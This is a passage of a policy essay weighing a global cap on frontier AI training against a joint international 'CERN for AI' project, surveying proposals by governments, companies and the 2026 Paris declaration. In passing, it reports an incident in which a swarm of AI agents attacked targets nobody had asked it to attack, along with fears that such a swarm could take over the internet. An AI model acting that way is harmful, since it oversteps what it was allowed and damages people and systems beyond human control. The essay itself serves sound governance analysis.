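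A stricter cap would make training even cheaper. Grok 4's training cost about $480 million and used roughly 500 times as much compute as MAGIC's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows, so a run at the cap would cost about $1 million. The consortium could use ten times that compute for about $10 million, which a single university might afford. But existing models would remain in use, and members would not be satisfied with a consortium model much worse than the ones they already had.

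Besides training, the consortium would have to pay for inspectors, protection against the most capable spies, and the slow work of checking whether its systems were safe. A ban would not make any of these cheaper, and it would create the need for the inspectors.

With a ban on national development, the difficulty is getting countries to agree rather than finding the money. According to the blueprint, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. No coalition of other countries can therefore stop frontier AI from advancing.

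### Europe's "CERN for AI"

The European Union is the most likely place for a joint AI project to start, because it already has a common budget and common courts. The Centre for Future Generations has proposed a European AI laboratory comparable in scale to the leading ones. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris that she had launched the idea of a "CERN of AI".

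The Commission's programmes are much more modest. Its Gigafactories would supply computing power to many users. RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, began as a pilot in November 2025 with about €107 million, roughly a quarter of what it cost to train Grok 4. It is a virtual institute that gives scientists computing power, data and funding for their own projects, so it would not train a frontier model itself.

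Hoos and Irgens, who lead the CAIRNE confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They attribute CERN's success to a treaty between governments, purely public money, independence from companies and from any one state, funding that outlasts elections, a council with both a scientist and a political delegate from each country, and a single site where people work before returning home. The Gigafactories and the Commission's AI-for-science funding meet almost none of these conditions.

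They are right that a bundle of grants is not a laboratory, but CAIRNE's members would benefit if a laboratory were funded instead. The list also fits CERN better than it fits a project to build frontier AI quickly. Hoos also helped write the Oxford Martin blueprint, which calls for a partnership with rapid decisions and several core sites. A treaty gives a project stable money, but CERN took about five years to set up. If frontier training compute grew fivefold each year, it would increase more than 3,000 times in that period.

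None of Hoos and Irgens's six conditions restricts anyone else's work. The European debate is about sovereignty, and a government that wants its own frontier model in order to be independent may not welcome a cap that forbids it to build one.

Governments and companies have made smaller arrangements. In December 2024, Canada promised up to C$240 million towards computing power for Cohere, a Toronto developer. The blueprint calls this the "national champions" approach and objects that each country pays separately for the same infrastructure. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reports a pact among companies including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, whose projects might yield up to €150 billion a year. The companies want to speed up AI, and no government is a partner.

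### A plan that nobody could sign yet

Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle to a global "CERN for AI" is that nobody has written a detailed plan. He says the idea has a low "policy readiness level", a term adapted from the scale engineers use to rate how close a technology is to working. The open questions he lists include which countries would join, what companies would get for taking part, whether the project would absorb existing laboratories or work beside them, who would sell the results, and in what order all this would happen.

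In his own sketch, a small coalition of companies and countries would first design secure chips and data centres. It would then pool safety research and agree on how to proceed before building systems well beyond human ability and distributing smaller versions around the world. He expects the steps to overlap.

Starting with security would let companies begin without merging or revealing their methods, an advantage Brundage only partly develops. They could share a guarded site and its power supply while keeping separate chips. Chipmakers might cooperate too. At present, an American company can either sell its best chips to a distrusted country on little more than a promise or not sell them at all. If a chip's location and use could be verified, some sales might be allowed subject to those checks. The same features would help inspectors enforce a cap, so developing them would be useful under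 any of the designs.

I doubt that better drafting would be enough, and Brundage does not claim it would. The Baruch Plan was detailed and had the American government's support, but the Soviet Union still would not accept it. Brundage's argument is strongest for undecided governments, which might agree if they saw the terms.

### What the companies have asked for

In 2026 the leading American developers began asking for limits on their own work. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to back international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

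Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the phrase in September. In 2023 he had thought slowing down made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a limit on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

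Amodei's follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines American legislation that would require developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. MAGIC, by contrast, would wait until it had proof of safety. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first.

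OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI but proposes to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards before each step up. The suggested measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also be harder to police than a compute cap, because inspectors can count chips from outside but need access to a model to measure its perplexity.

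Neither proposal includes a joint project to build AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the main exception among the heads of leading companies. In February 2025 he called for a "CERN for AGI", an international research collaboration to make the technology as safe as possible, alongside a body like the IAEA that would watch for unsafe projects. This is close to combining a joint project with limits on other development, though watching for unsafe projects is much weaker than forbidding everyone else's.

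*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleaded on the same day for strict limits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping the rules to suit itself. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had argued in September that the laboratories did not need Washington's permission to slow down.

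Sacks is right that any one company could slow down tomorrow, but it would lose customers to the others, and rivals who agreed to slow down together might break competition law. Amodei says that some useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial races are dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning this one and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting the pace of development now would tend to preserve its lead.

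A consortium would remove some of that suspicion, because no company would keep a lead above the cap. For the same reason, companies have much more to lose from a consortium. They would have to hand over models, release key staff and tell investors that their largest expected profits now belonged to a treaty organisation. To address this, "Intelsat for AGI" proposes that the consortium hire one or more companies to do the work, which might win over those companies but make bitter opponents of the rest.

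### Washington and Beijing

The American government has so far preferred voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the six companies are Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

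Audits could become the start of an inspectorate if Congress made them compulsory. But an administration that wants companies to press ahead with AI development is unlikely to close their frontier laboratories, and neither MAGIC nor "Intelsat for AGI" can begin without American consent.

China has also asked for new international bodies, but for different reasons. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries get access to AI. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. Beijing might therefore like a consortium's sharing of benefits, but it would probably see a cap designed by American allies as the kind of obstruction it opposes, and MacAskill's plan to bring China in later, as an ordinary member, would not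 help.

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on a little. In September 2026, around a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, and wants more cooperation on safety while the United States holds "the line on export controls". Under this approach, the United States would ask China to slow down without offering it chips or a share of the results. That may work if fear of an accident is enough to persuade Beijing. The proposal to pair a ban with a joint project was designed for situations where such fear is not enough.

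### The Paris declaration as a measure of agreement

On 9 November 2026 President Macron gathered about 50 people, many of them by video, to agree on a declaration about the safety of advanced AI. The declaration is a useful test because governments and companies signed the same text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments at the signing (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies because the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer appears.

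The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository that might hold testing tools and results. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build ways to shut down their models, even during training. Everyone promises to improve how they share warnings about serious incidents, and governments promise whistleblowers a confidential channel.

The declaration does not commit anyone to joint development. Its opening sentence mentions a "common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence", but the text provides for no laboratory, budget or shared computing power. It also sets no cap on national development. Developers must meet safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so those authorities keep the power to decide. The declaration also says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the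 risks alone, which would be hard to cite in support of a sole builder.

The two published versions differ slightly in wording. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", and the Dutch text adds "verification", which slightly helps anyone who wants inspectors.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments whose consent a ban would need most, did not sign it, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Google and Meta did not sign either.

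Those two governments do sign weaker texts. After the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, both joined a statement calling for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* counted 86 countries, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives 91 countries and international organisations. It contains no binding commitments. The Paris text is not binding either, but it says more precisely what signatories should do, and it attracted about a tenth as many governments. (Paris was also a much smaller meeting and stayed open to new signatures, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.)

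| Who | Joint building | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Only of tools for pacing | Wants the means to pace automated AI development |
| Amodei | Not proposed | Legal limits on speed at home; coordination with China |
| Altman and Brockman | Not proposed | Agreed limits on capability |
| Hassabis | A "CERN for AGI" | A monitor for unsafe projects |
| White House | Not proposed | Voluntary controls and audits |
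| China | A cooperation organisation that shares access | Opposes obstruction by exclusive groups |
| Paris signatories | Not proposed | Shutdown mechanisms and national standards, without a cap |

The table suggests that limits have more support than joint building, at least among people who already build frontier AI. Hardly anyone with power has asked for both. The preference for limits is unsurprising, because a limit that applies to everybody leaves the companies ranked roughly as they are now, while a joint builder would replace them. Governments without a frontier company have the opposite interest, and the blueprint reflects that interest.

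### Starting with a coalition of smaller states

Bridge powers could begin without waiting for anyone else. Four of the six G7 members other than the United States already back the Paris declaration: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, which is a substantial sum for a shared purpose, though it would pay for less than half of a training run like Grok 4's. Brundage's plan also starts small and grows. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. A coalition of bridge powers could present its terms to the United States and China together there.

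A coalition risks adding one more competitor to the race. Its frontier models would give it bargaining power in later negotiations, as the blueprint says. But a government that had spent billions to reach the frontier would be reluctant to accept a cap that wasted the money, and its new laboratory would lobby against it, as any other laboratory would.

The founders' treaty could commit the project to stop training above a stated limit as soon as the United States and China accepted the same limit. The founders could also spend early funding on safety research, secure data centres and small verified systems, all of which would still be useful under a ban.

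### Parallel national bans

Hausenloy and colleagues expect the United States and a few other countries to impose national moratoria first and turn them into a treaty later. An American law and a Chinese law would together cover about 90% of the computing power counted in the blueprint. The American law would also avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires.

Neither country wants to go first. Each could reduce the risk of doing so by passing a law that took effect only when the other passed a matching one. Inspections would have to begin when the laws took effect so that each government could check the other's compliance. The two governments would also need to control chip exports, or developers could move their largest training runs to a third country.

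Amodei's proposed legislation comes closest to a first step, since it would let the American government block training. The government could later use that power to enforce a cap, but it might also decide that a domestic regulator is enough. The consortium would come last on this route, if at all, and states might find that the bans held without it.

### A deal after a shock

Some supporters expect governments to act only after an AI causes serious harm. Disasters do speed up diplomacy. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states adopted two conventions through the IAEA, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. Neither put reactors under international control, and a general convention on nuclear safety followed only in 1994.

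The reaction to the swarm that alarmed Amodei looks similar so far. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. A White House accord, a hotline and the Paris declaration followed within about four months, and all three rely on reporting, testing and voluntary controls. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An event like that might well lead to binding limits.

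An AI disaster might push governments away from a joint project just as easily as toward one. A disaster makes leaders want protection without making them trust each other, so if people blamed a foreign country, the natural response would be a national project with more money and secrecy. The atomic bomb was a greater shock than any AI incident has been, and it led to the Baruch Plan and then to an arms race.

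Frightened governments tend to use whatever text is ready. MIRI's draft treaty is complete, with thresholds and inspection rules, and it exempts no developer from its limits. Of the proposals for joint development, "Intelsat for AGI" has only a rough draft and MAGIC has no treaty text. A deal reached next year would therefore probably ban frontier training without setting up a joint project to do it.
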